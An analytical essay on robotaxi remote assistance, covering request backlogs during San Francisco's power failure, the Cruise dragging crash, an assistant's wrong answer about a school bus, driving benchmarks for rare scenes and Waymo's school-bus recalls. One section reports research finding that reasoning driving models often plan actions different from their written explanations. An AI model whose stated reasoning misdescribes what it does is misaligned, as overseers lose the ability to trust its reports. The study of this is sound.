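Where a self-driving vehicle waits for help may affect its level on the industry's scale of automation. The legal scholar Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 rather than level 4. A level 3 vehicle relies on a person to take over, while a level 4 vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself.

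### From the car's question to the person's answer

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The simplest requests are to check whether the car is empty or clean, and harder ones are to provide a path around an obstacle.

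The assistant looks at the scene and enters an answer or suggests a path. Meanwhile, the car stays in control of its driving and keeps trying to resolve the question itself. Waymo says the car usually does so before the assistant replies. If the car still needs the advice, its software checks the advice against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The assistant then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from a car in another city.

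Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February of that year about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way signal delay was about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. About half the assistants work in the Philippines, according to the letter.

These delays cover only transmission. The whole exchange, including the time the assistant takes to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 25 mph travels less than 3 m in 250 milliseconds, but 56 m in five seconds. An assistant therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo does not expect assistants to do so.

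*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, treats transmission delay as a serious danger and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving unsafe. That research concerns people steering from a distance. For a car that has already stopped, another tenth of a second hardly matters compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene. Delay matters more for companies that allow remote driving. Tesla's operators may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph, and the newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also use remote driving.

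Koopman thinks the safety of such a hybrid of computer and person depends on four conditions. The car must know when to ask, the assistant must understand the scene, the assistant must have enough time and control to resolve it, and the company must keep the assistant's own mistakes acceptably rare. He adds that every robotaxi incident in the news is, in a real sense, a failure of one of these. That is nearly true by definition, since any mistake a car makes on its own counts as a failure to ask in time, but the conditions still help show what went wrong.

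### Knowing when to ask

Koopman calls this a huge technical challenge because machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases. His example of dry, damp and flooded roads can show why. Suppose a network uses a single wetness reading, x, to label a road as dry or wet. In its training data, dry roads have readings near 0 and wet roads have readings near 4, and the network has learned this formula:

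confidence that the road is wet = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 2)))

At a reading of 4, the network is 98% confident that the road is wet. For a damp road with a reading of 2, its confidence is 50%, so a rule to ask for help whenever confidence falls below 90% would catch this case. For a flooded road with a reading of 10, its confidence is above 99.9999%. The network is more confident that the flooded road is an ordinary wet road than it was about a typical wet road in training, so the vehicle would not ask for help under this rule.

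This happens because the network has learned only where the boundary between dry and wet lies, and the flood is far from that boundary. A real network uses far more than one reading but can fail in the same way. Its confidence scores usually have to add up to 100% across the labels it was trained on, with no share left for "none of these".

Engineers can train several networks on the same data and check whether their predictions differ. If one network had learned the correct formula for stopping distance and another had learned a straight line that fits only at lower speeds, their predictions would differ at 30 m/s, which is a good reason for the car to slow down or ask a person. But if both had learned the straight line, their predictions would agree and be wrong. Networks that learn from the same recordings can easily share a mistake, and running several of them takes more computing power.

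To measure reconstruction error, a network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. A network trained on ordinary roads should rebuild such roads well and unfamiliar objects badly, so the software compares the original with the rebuilt image, pixel by pixel, and treats a large difference as a warning. But some images are easier to rebuild than others. The network might rebuild a smooth sheet of brown water almost perfectly, which triggers no warning, and rebuild a harmless hedge in dappled sunlight badly enough to trigger one.

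None of these methods is well suited to familiar things in an unfamiliar combination. A student's T-shirt with a stop sign on it contains nothing that looks new. A rolling road block doesn't either, since the training data surely include patrol cars with their lights on. The prediction software might do better with the road block, because a patrol car that weaves across every lane keeps departing from its expected path. A self-driving car that asked for help after several such failed predictions could notice the road block without knowing what it was, but it would still have no reason to ask about the T-shirt.

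Researchers compare detectors on public sets of photographs. One benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, contains pictures of roads with things that do not belong there, such as animals, and the detector has to mark the pixels these cover. A common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector marks by mistake when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the anomalous ones. At a rate of 1%, the detector wrongly marks 20,000 pixels in a picture with two million ordinary ones. The software must then decide whether these pixels form an object or are scattered noise.

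The benchmark's main set of anomalies has only 100 test photographs. A detector that misses 3% of strange objects would have about a 5% chance of finding the strange object in all 100. The test uses still pictures, so it can't show whether a moving car would detect an object early enough to stop, or whether the car would recognise odd behaviour. Even an excellent score is therefore weak evidence that a car will ask for help when it should.

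Developers can partly make up for poor detection by having the car ask more often. False alarms do less harm here than in a car that rewrites its own rules, because a needless question usually causes only a short delay. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could give 8,400 an hour, or about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in February 2026, so the assistants could have answered about one request every three miles. This is an upper limit that assumes both the answering time and an even flow of requests. The real rate is unknown because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants step in. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says that requests per mile have fallen substantially.

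### Seeing what happened before the call

A person who joins in the middle of an incident may not know how it began. Koopman suggests that assistants may need to review earlier events to find out, for example, whether the car knocked down a pedestrian who is lying on the ground or whether something is under its wheels.

Both questions would have mattered in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her as well, then stopped. Its software wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane makes sense after a side impact, so the car began to pull over, and it dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

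Staying still would have been safer than pulling over, although a stationary car in a traffic lane usually looks like the worse choice. No rule required the car to wait until a person had checked underneath it. At its top speed of 7 mph, the car would cover 20 feet in about two seconds, so an assistant alerted at the moment of impact could hardly have understood the scene in time to stop the car. To help, the assistant would have needed the power to approve the manoeuvre before it began.

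Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to study the crash, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout. But the first short clip that Cruise employees watched that night ended before the car pulled over, so it did not show the dragging. A remote assistant with the same clip would have understood the first collision but would not have known that the car then dragged her.

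California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Developers still have to decide whether a car should move or stay put after a crash. In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars should pull over when they detect a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. That is reasonable after most collisions, provided the car can tell when someone is underneath it.

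### Eight hundred cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited for answers at junctions that were already congested.

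The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages, including many repeat stops by the same cars.

By a rough calculation, 70 assistants could quickly fall behind. If they all worked only on San Francisco and took 30 seconds per answer, they could give 140 answers a minute. If 800 cars asked at once, the last would wait nearly six minutes. If each car had to ask again at the next dark junction, it would get through only about one junction every six minutes. The actual wait could have been shorter, because the cars did not ask at every junction, or longer, because other cities needed assistants too.

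The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car that has received an answer still can't move if the robotaxi in front of it is waiting for one. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays, longer than a staff shortage alone would produce. He was speculating about this case, but Waymo has since told the city that it created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

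The waiting cars disrupted the emergency response. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The 7,000 crossings support him, since the cars could evidently drive through dark junctions. The software still contributed, because Waymo had programmed the cars to ask a question in a situation that hundreds of them would face at the same time. Waymo's managers also stopped the service late. They told the city that they had wanted to get riders to their destinations and that the power company's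 estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic.

A power failure can also cut the link between the cars and the assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks went down. Waymo's account of a backlog implies that many requests still got through, so lost connections can't be the whole explanation. But they have stopped robotaxis before. Marcus's *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* describes ten cars that lost contact with their control centre in August 2023 and stalled in the middle of a busy street. Waymo says its cars can pull over without a connection, but a jammed street may leave them no room.

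### An answer with nowhere to go

More staff would not have solved every problem on 4 July 2026, when over 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, some until their batteries ran out. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some and tow trucks removed others. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times, adds that some people were stuck behind the robotaxis for more than three hours.

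Even an assistant who understood all of this perfectly could have done little, because they could suggest a path only if one existed, and a crowd can fill a gap before the car moves into it. Human drivers also get stuck in such crowds, but they can lower a window, talk to a police officer and follow directions over a kerb or the wrong way down a street.

Waymo deliberately limits what its assistants can do. As of February 2026, the company had a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but only specially trained staff could use it, and they had never used it outside training. An assistant can't overrule a car that rejects a suggestion. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* describes a video by a rider in Atlanta whose car stopped sideways across a road after it came to a row of hanging chains. A representative told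 him that the car was "not taking my suggestion" and went to get a specialist. The account comes only from the rider, but the car's refusal fits Waymo's description of its design.

Giving assistants more control would free some stuck cars but create other dangers. A person steering remotely through a crowd would depend on delayed camera images that may not show a child beside the wheel. Transmission delay, which matters little when assistants only give advice, would matter a great deal. Tesla's low speed limit reduces this danger. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 m during a 300-millisecond delay, which is too far in a dense crowd but tolerable on an empty shoulder.

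Stopping and asking a person works best when someone has already identified the situations where it won't work. The 4 July fireworks were scheduled in advance, and Waymo would have done better to keep its cars away. It could have shrunk its operating area for the evening and set a time by which the last car had to leave.

### When the assistant is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence from video. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three human drivers passed it in the next lane. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went by, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan,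 replied "No". The car and then the driver behind it passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

As supporters of this approach want, the car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent the assistant a clear question. The assistant only had to answer yes. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it is also investigating other cases in which Waymo cars passed the district's buses.

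Neither the lack of an American driving licence nor an outdated picture from a slow connection seems likely to explain the assistant's mistake, though Markey's office raises both possibilities. Waymo accepts local licences for assistants in the Philippines, but this assistant was in Michigan. And a delay of a quarter of a second would barely change the picture of a stationary bus with its stop arms out.

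His office's point about the companies' assurances is stronger. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, yet this car followed it. Waymo's software can check whether a suggested path would hit something, and the lane past the bus was presumably clear. The advice was wrong because of what the stop arms meant, which is what the car had asked about. Koopman similarly argues that a car able to recognise an assistant's mistake about a traffic light would not have needed to ask.

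The car could still give some weight to its own doubts. Suppose its sensors put the chance of an active school bus at 70%, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is active is:

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%

A chance of about one in 22 is much too high when children may be crossing. If the car required a second "No" from another assistant, and the two made mistakes independently, the chance would fall to about one in 1,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both would be watching the same video and might be misled by the same awkward angle. Waiting for an inactive bus wastes a minute or so, while passing an active one could kill a child, so a sensible rule would make it harder for an assistant to send the car past a possible school bus than to keep it waiting.

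According to Waymo's letter, assistants must also pass a test for each type of request, and an assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have had more training. These safeguards should make errors rarer, but they can't stop a car that has already received the wrong answer.

### What staff and software can fix

Supporters can reply that a company can fix most of these failures without a breakthrough in artificial intelligence. It can hire more assistants, sort requests better and write clearer questions. The power failure is their best example. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a Waymo manager who admitted that the company "did not perform well" and said it now always keeps a communication line open for large events. Waymo also gave its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions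 more decisively, and increased training for the people who answer its emergency hotline.

Giving the cars this information probably helped more than extra staff would have. To answer 800 simultaneous requests within a minute, at 30 seconds each, Waymo would need 400 assistants. If the cars handled 90% of those cases without asking, the existing 70 assistants could answer the remaining 80 requests within a minute. But a car that asks less often makes more decisions alone, so it needs to be right about which dark junctions are safe to cross. Thousands of crossings gave Waymo good grounds for this change, but it would have no such record for the first earthquake its cars encounter.

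The repair also made a power failure something Waymo had prepared for, like an entry in a scenario catalogue. Assistants are most useful for situations that nobody has listed, and Koopman warns that hurricanes and earthquakes could again produce many requests at once. Companies therefore need a plan for handling too many requests that works even when they don't know the cause. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, will put fewer cars on the road, call in more assistants or move requests to another centre. Taking cars off the road is a sound response to any shortage of assistants, but it works only if the cars can still get out of the way.

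Cost limits how many assistants a company can employ. At one assistant for every 43 cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 on duty at all times. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, so it may need far fewer on an ordinary day, but a smaller team would be easier to overwhelm when requests surge. The Italian site Blasting News reports that Waymo claims to have improved its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis, without saying how many it could add. At the city's hearing in March 2026, the company also declined to say when its capacity would grow, or how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic in December.

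Those changes were partly tested on 18 November 2026. Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars again stopped in junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. One stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers steered around it. Stopping was better than driving into deep water, and Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. instead of waiting until evening. But the stopped cars were in the way, and Waymo has not said whether they were waiting for an assistant.

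## How learned and rule-based systems perform on rare scenes

Published tests of driving software on rare scenes offer the most direct public evidence on whether rules or learning handle such scenes better, but the results depend on which scenes the researchers pick and how they score a path. The tests compare how well systems cope on their own, without anyone to ask for help. Some would give a robotaxi a score of zero for stopping behind a crash, even though stopping and asking for help may be the right thing to do.

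### How researchers pick rare scenes

Waymo took its 4,021 long-tail scenes from its own driving logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how software searched the logs for 11 categories of scene, including roadworks, cyclists and debris. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the software kept 0.1%, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that, leaving about 0.03%. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in February 2026, so the same share would be about 1,200 miles a week.

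*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 20,000 clips from Motional, another robotaxi developer. A language model rated the difficulty of each candidate clip from 1 to 10, and experts checked those rated 5 or higher, confirming 82% of them. An unusual object qualified a clip only if it made the recorded vehicle brake, yield or otherwise change its behaviour. This rule excludes a horse standing quietly in a field, but also any scene in which the driver should have reacted and didn't. Motional's vice president Kannan (2026) writes in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that the clips amount to 105 hours out of 10,000, or about 1%. Motional's rare scenes are therefore roughly 30 times as common as Waymo's.

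Wagner, Taş and colleagues chose scenes for a third set, KITScenes LongTail, partly by looking for what an older public dataset, nuScenes, lacks (*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, 2026). About 88% of the scenes in nuScenes take place in daylight, and its top speed is about 60 km/h, so the researchers count driving at night and overtaking at over 100 km/h as long-tail. Both may be edge cases for a model trained on nuScenes, but German drivers encounter them every day.

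Researchers can also alter ordinary recordings. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) added crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers to scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs with its own simulator. They also searched nuPlan for scenes in which a good planner did badly. Of the 51 they found, 28 were hard only because of flaws in the simulation, such as a car that was off the road at the start.

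### How researchers score a path

The simplest score is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. By this measure, a plan that hits an obstacle can score better than one that avoids it. If a mattress lies in the middle of a lane and the human driver passed 2 m to its left, a plan that passes 2 m to its right is 4 m from the recorded path at that point, while a plan that goes straight over the mattress is only 2 m away. A small distance is also weak evidence that a model understands the scene. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which software did well on nuScenes by extending the car's past motion, without using the cameras.

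For Waymo's scenes, experts rate three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one must score above 6. A system does well if its plan is close to a highly rated path. It can therefore pass a mattress in the road on either side, provided the experts rated a path on each side highly. It can also leave the road briefly in an emergency.

Huang and colleagues use a formula in which each part runs from 0 to 1:

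score = 100 × no collision × on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × likeness to the human's path)

The first two parts multiply everything else, so a plan that hits something scores zero. Half of the remaining score depends on how closely the plan matches the recorded path. A plan that passed the mattress safely on the other side would get 50 if it earned full marks for progress and comfort but none for matching the path.

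All three sets are open-loop tests, which score a plan without driving it. For a closed-loop test, researchers must also simulate the surroundings.

### Seven models on German roads

KITScenes LongTail contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios, recorded over two years around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The researchers reserved 400 for testing. They tested each model zero-shot, as published and without training it on any of these recordings. A model receives camera images, the car's past motion and an instruction such as "use right lane", then plans the next five seconds.

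The researchers compare the plan with three reference paths for each scenario. A plan scores up to 10 if it closely matches the expert's path, up to 7 if it matches a path at the wrong speed, and up to 4 if it matches a reasonable path that ignores the instruction. It scores 1 if it leaves the road without crashing and 0 if it crashes. A plan that stays on the road and doesn't crash loses a point if it is much jerkier than the reference path and another if it winds much more.

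A plan that partly matches a reference path gets that path's score multiplied by a similarity between 0 and 1. For example, a left turn with a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed path, which scores 7, gets 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5, minus any penalty for discomfort.

| Model | Type | Mean score | Mean score with reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | End-to-end | 3.29 | – |
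| DMAD | End-to-end | 3.52 | – |
| Epona | World model | 2.74 | – |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | Reasoning | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. This holds for OneVL and the two Alpamayo models, but AutoVLA scored below both conventional end-to-end models. Its plans were on average 22 m from the expert's path, compared with about 10 or 11 m for the conventional models. Removing the reasoning hardly changed any score (last column of the table), so the Alpamayo models' lead over UniAD must come mostly from something else, such as their training data.

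The results of models not built for driving are stronger evidence of generalisation. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05, each with only one image from the front camera. Both scored higher than the conventional driving models, which received images from all the cameras.

All these scores are low. Wagner and colleagues take a mean of about 4 as a sign that the typical plan is safe but ignores the instruction. But five of the seven models in the table have a median of 3.5, the score for a plan that resembles none of the references, so the typical plan may not be safe. With only three references per scenario, a plan could lead to a crash that none of them shows and still score 3.5, more than a plan that left the road harmlessly.

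### Models that do not do what they write

The researchers also checked whether the models' driving plans matched their written explanations. In one example, a model writes that it will slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of its lane is closed, then plans to drive straight on at the same speed. A classifier extracted four actions from each explanation, one for steering and one for speed in each of two periods, and compared them with the plan. Depending on the model, all four matched in only 3% to 50% of scenarios. Because a single mismatch fails the whole scenario, Alpamayo 2 scored 14% on this measure even though its plans matched 56% of the individual actions.

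When a model's written actions disagreed with its planned path, the written actions were usually better. Wagner and colleagues used simple equations of motion to turn the written actions into paths, which raised the scores of eight of the ten reasoning models they tested. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, which were the best planners in the test and planned better paths than they described. These two still planned fairly sensibly when the researchers made their written reasoning nonsensical. Manalu and colleagues similarly found that editing an explanation barely changed the path.

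Relying on written actions also limits how well a system can drive. Even the human expert's own actions, put through the same equations, produced paths that scored only 5.93. A phrase such as "steer slightly left" leaves out much of what a driver does with the wheel.

### The effect of training on similar scenes

The ranking changes on Motional's clips, where Alpamayo 1.5 scored 50.45 out of 100, below UniAD (55.65), another end-to-end model called DiffusionDrive (57.86), and AutoVLA (59.05). Alpamayo 1.5 was at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues trained the other three on 17,000 of the clips and tested it zero-shot. It also lost points under the scoring formula because its paths were much less like the recorded drivers' than DiffusionDrive's were, though it avoided collisions about as well.

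The researchers' own model, nuVLA, scored highest, at 73.09. A version trained on a different dataset, NAVSIM, scored 52.63 on these clips. Training on Motional's clips instead raised the score to 64.98, and adding labels that explain the scenes and decisions raised it to 73.09. Other models may beat this in a public challenge, whose winners Motional plans to choose in December 2026.

Those labels helped during training, but writing out reasons while driving did not. A version that wrote its reasons first scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, while a comparable version that produced the path directly scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 34 m in 1.7 seconds and 4 m in 0.2 seconds.

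### Rule-based planners in the same tests

Hallgarten and colleagues built a closed-loop test called interPlan from altered nuPlan scenes. It gives planners the exact position of every object, so it tests planning without perception. The best rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 42 out of 100 on interPlan, down from 92 on ordinary scenes. Two simpler rule-based planners scored 31 each. Five learned planners, none of which had trained on the altered scenes, scored between 4 and 25.

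| Scene (ten of each) | Best rule-based planner | Best learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 21 | 18 |
| Crashed cars in the lane | 0 | 18 |
| Jaywalker | 66 | 56 |
| Edging round a parked car | 74 | 36 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 8 |
| Changing lane in light traffic | 71 | 40 |
| Changing lane in heavy traffic | 70 | 44 |

PDM-Closed follows the centre of its lane and can shift sideways a little, which is enough to pass a parked car but not a crash site. It stopped behind the crashed cars and scored zero, the same as if it had hit them. In the lane-change scenes, it scored 62 without ever changing lane, because staying in lane is smooth and safe. Hallgarten and colleagues also built a hybrid, in which a language model chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carried it out, and it scored higher than any of the other planners.

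Newer work supports the same ranking. Ghosh and colleagues ran five planners on 2,201 of their simulated roadworks scenes, again giving the planners perfect knowledge of every object.

| Planner | Type | Score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 53.0 | 2.2% |
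| Pluto with a rule-based safety check | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% |

Adding a rule-based check to Pluto, a learned planner, raised its score by almost 25 points. Removing all moving traffic improved most scores only slightly, so the main difficulty was the layout of the cones and barriers. Even the best planners often failed to change lanes where the roadworks required it.

Engineers can write a missing manoeuvre into a rule-based planner. The rule-based planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026), which can change lanes and relax some of its rules, nearly doubled the best earlier rule-based score on interPlan. Combined with a language-based planner, it scored 74. Another hybrid, *Mosaic* (2026), scored 54.10. The two figures may not be comparable, since the version of interPlan that Ghosh and colleagues list has 335 scenes, up from 80. In scenes with crashed cars, the two planners that *Mosaic* combines each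 scored zero alone but 29.80 together.

In these comparisons, rule-based planners do better than learned ones, and hybrids do better than both. But the tests give planners perfect knowledge of every object, which probably inflates the results of rule-based planners because they depend on a correct description of the scene. None of the tests includes a large model that drives from camera images, such as Alpamayo 2.

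### Where each kind of system fails

Rule-based planners mostly fail by getting stuck. They do worst when they can proceed only by doing something normally wrong, such as crossing into the oncoming lane to pass a crash. Learned planners fail less predictably. In the roadworks test, PlanTF hardly moved, while Diffusion Planner had a collision in about half its runs. A company with remote assistants would much rather have a planner that gets stuck than one that crashes, because an assistant can help a stationary car but can't undo a collision. The benchmark scores don't reflect this preference.

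Vision-language-action models have other weaknesses. In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) split the driving between two such models. One writes a detailed instruction based on the scene, and the other turns the instruction and the camera image into a path. They tested the pair in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, on 80 routes they selected as long-tail from the 220 in the Bench2Drive benchmark. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each traffic offence or collision.

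SteerVLA scored 91.91 on these routes, compared with 83.87 for SimLingo, the best earlier model. Nearly all of this gain came from roadworks, traffic accidents and blocked junctions. At roadworks, the score rose from 62.66 to 96.50. SteerVLA did worst when another car ran a red light (72.06) and when an emergency vehicle needed to pass (76.00). It has only a front camera, so it can't see an ambulance coming up behind. It also recovers badly from its own mistakes, such as changing lane too early, as models trained mostly on good driving tend to.

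The 80 routes may not be especially hard, since SteerVLA scored slightly higher on them than on the whole benchmark (90.71). Both models were also trained on driving in the same simulator, which may have included similar roadworks and accidents.

### Whether the test scenes were unforeseen

In a zero-shot test, a model has not trained on the test recordings, but it may have trained on similar scenes. The Alpamayo models had never trained on the Karlsruhe recordings, though their training data very likely include roadworks, rain and night driving. The crashed cars in interPlan are closer to new. Hallgarten and colleagues note that overlapping vehicles are rare or absent in real driving datasets, and most of the planners scored zero on the crash scenes. Engineers' knowledge plays the same role for rule-based planners as training data does for learned ones, and anyone who has improved a rule-based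 planner since 2024 could have read interPlan's list of scenes first.

Most of the benchmarks start from categories named in advance. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes a successor to interPlan that combines ten base scenes with eight templates to make 80 tests. Kannan thinks it is impossible to devise a protocol for every edge case, yet Motional also sorts its clips into predefined types, including one for unknown objects, such as debris and animals. Using categories to find scenes is reasonable, and a category such as "roadworks" can contain surprises, but a scene that fits no category is easy to miss. Waymo partly guards against this with an "others" category and a group of hand-picked scenes.

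A better test of generalisation would leave a whole category out of training and test on it. Huang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by limiting roadworks to 20% of nuVLA's training clips. The model's score on the unchanged test set fell from 73.09 to 68.12. The limit also reduced the total amount of training data, so the fall may not be due to the missing roadworks. If the missing roadworks did cause it, nuVLA depends on training examples of the kind of scene being tested, as Alpamayo-R1 seemed to.

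### From test scores to real driving

Wagner and colleagues compared their open-loop score with closed-loop driving in a simulator and found a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of that size accounts for only about a third of the variation in the closed-loop scores, and the check used only one model, SimLingo. Distance from the expert's path had a weaker correlation of −0.45 (−1 would be perfect, since a shorter distance is better). The new score is therefore an improvement, but a difference of a few tenths between two models is weak evidence of which would drive better.

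The simulated drivers in the closed-loop roadworks test follow simple rules and can't negotiate a merge or obey a worker with a flag. Ghosh and colleagues say it remains an open problem whether their results predict performance on real roads.

The systems in these tests also differ from the ones that carry passengers. SteerVLA needs 2.51 seconds for each decision, during which a car at 45 mph would travel about 50 m, but the simulator can pause until the decision is made. Many deployed robotaxis have lidar, detailed maps and remote assistants, which most of the tested models lack. Waymo and Motional have released test scenes for others to use, but they do not appear to have published scores for the software in their own cars. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that results on Waymo's scenes vary more among research models with a language component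 than among those without one.

### Scenes in which a physical limit has changed

None of these benchmarks includes a low bridge with snow under it, or any other loss of overhead clearance. Even if KITScenes LongTail included such a scene, it could not detect the problem, because it scores a path as a series of points on a flat map. A path under a bridge would get the same score for a low car as for a truck too tall to fit.

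The nearest case is a Bench2Drive category called "control loss", in which the car reaches a patch of road with poor grip and has to recover without hitting anything. SteerVLA and SimLingo both scored 100 on its five routes. These scores show that they can recover after a skid, but not that they would estimate the grip beforehand and slow down. Engineers could also run the dummy-beam test for low clearance in a simulator.

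## Whether repairs to known failures hold

A benchmark tests driving software on a fixed set of scenes, but a robotaxi company keeps changing its software in response to failures on the road. Hogan expects companies to learn to handle unforeseen situations this way, one recall at a time. That works only if each repair lasts and covers similar situations. If a repair covers only the street, sign or row of cones that prompted it, the company will have to repair the same weakness repeatedly.

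Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 is the best public evidence on whether repairs to known failures hold. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States has to tell NHTSA what went wrong, what it changed and when. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends to cars it owns. Outsiders can therefore compare the date of a repair with the dates of later failures.

### School buses

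Drivers in all 50 states must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping for these buses but setting off again too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, the software sometimes judged that the waiting car was obstructing the bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

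Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible, and the new prediction method may well have been better in general. The failure came from combining the two, so testing either feature alone could have missed it.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo sent out a software fix between 5 and 17 November. In December, it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It linked 12 police citations to the defect and reported no collisions. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

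On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus while students were boarding. The school district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. The district had counted five other incidents in November, after Waymo told it about the software changes, but some of those cars may not yet have received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, and says Waymo refused.

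The defect that Waymo repaired can't account for all the violations. Waymo received its 20th Austin citation of the school year for the 1 December incident, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Since Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, at least eight of the 20 had another cause or one that Waymo had not identified. Atlanta's school district reported six violations between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that occurred before the August release must also have had another cause.

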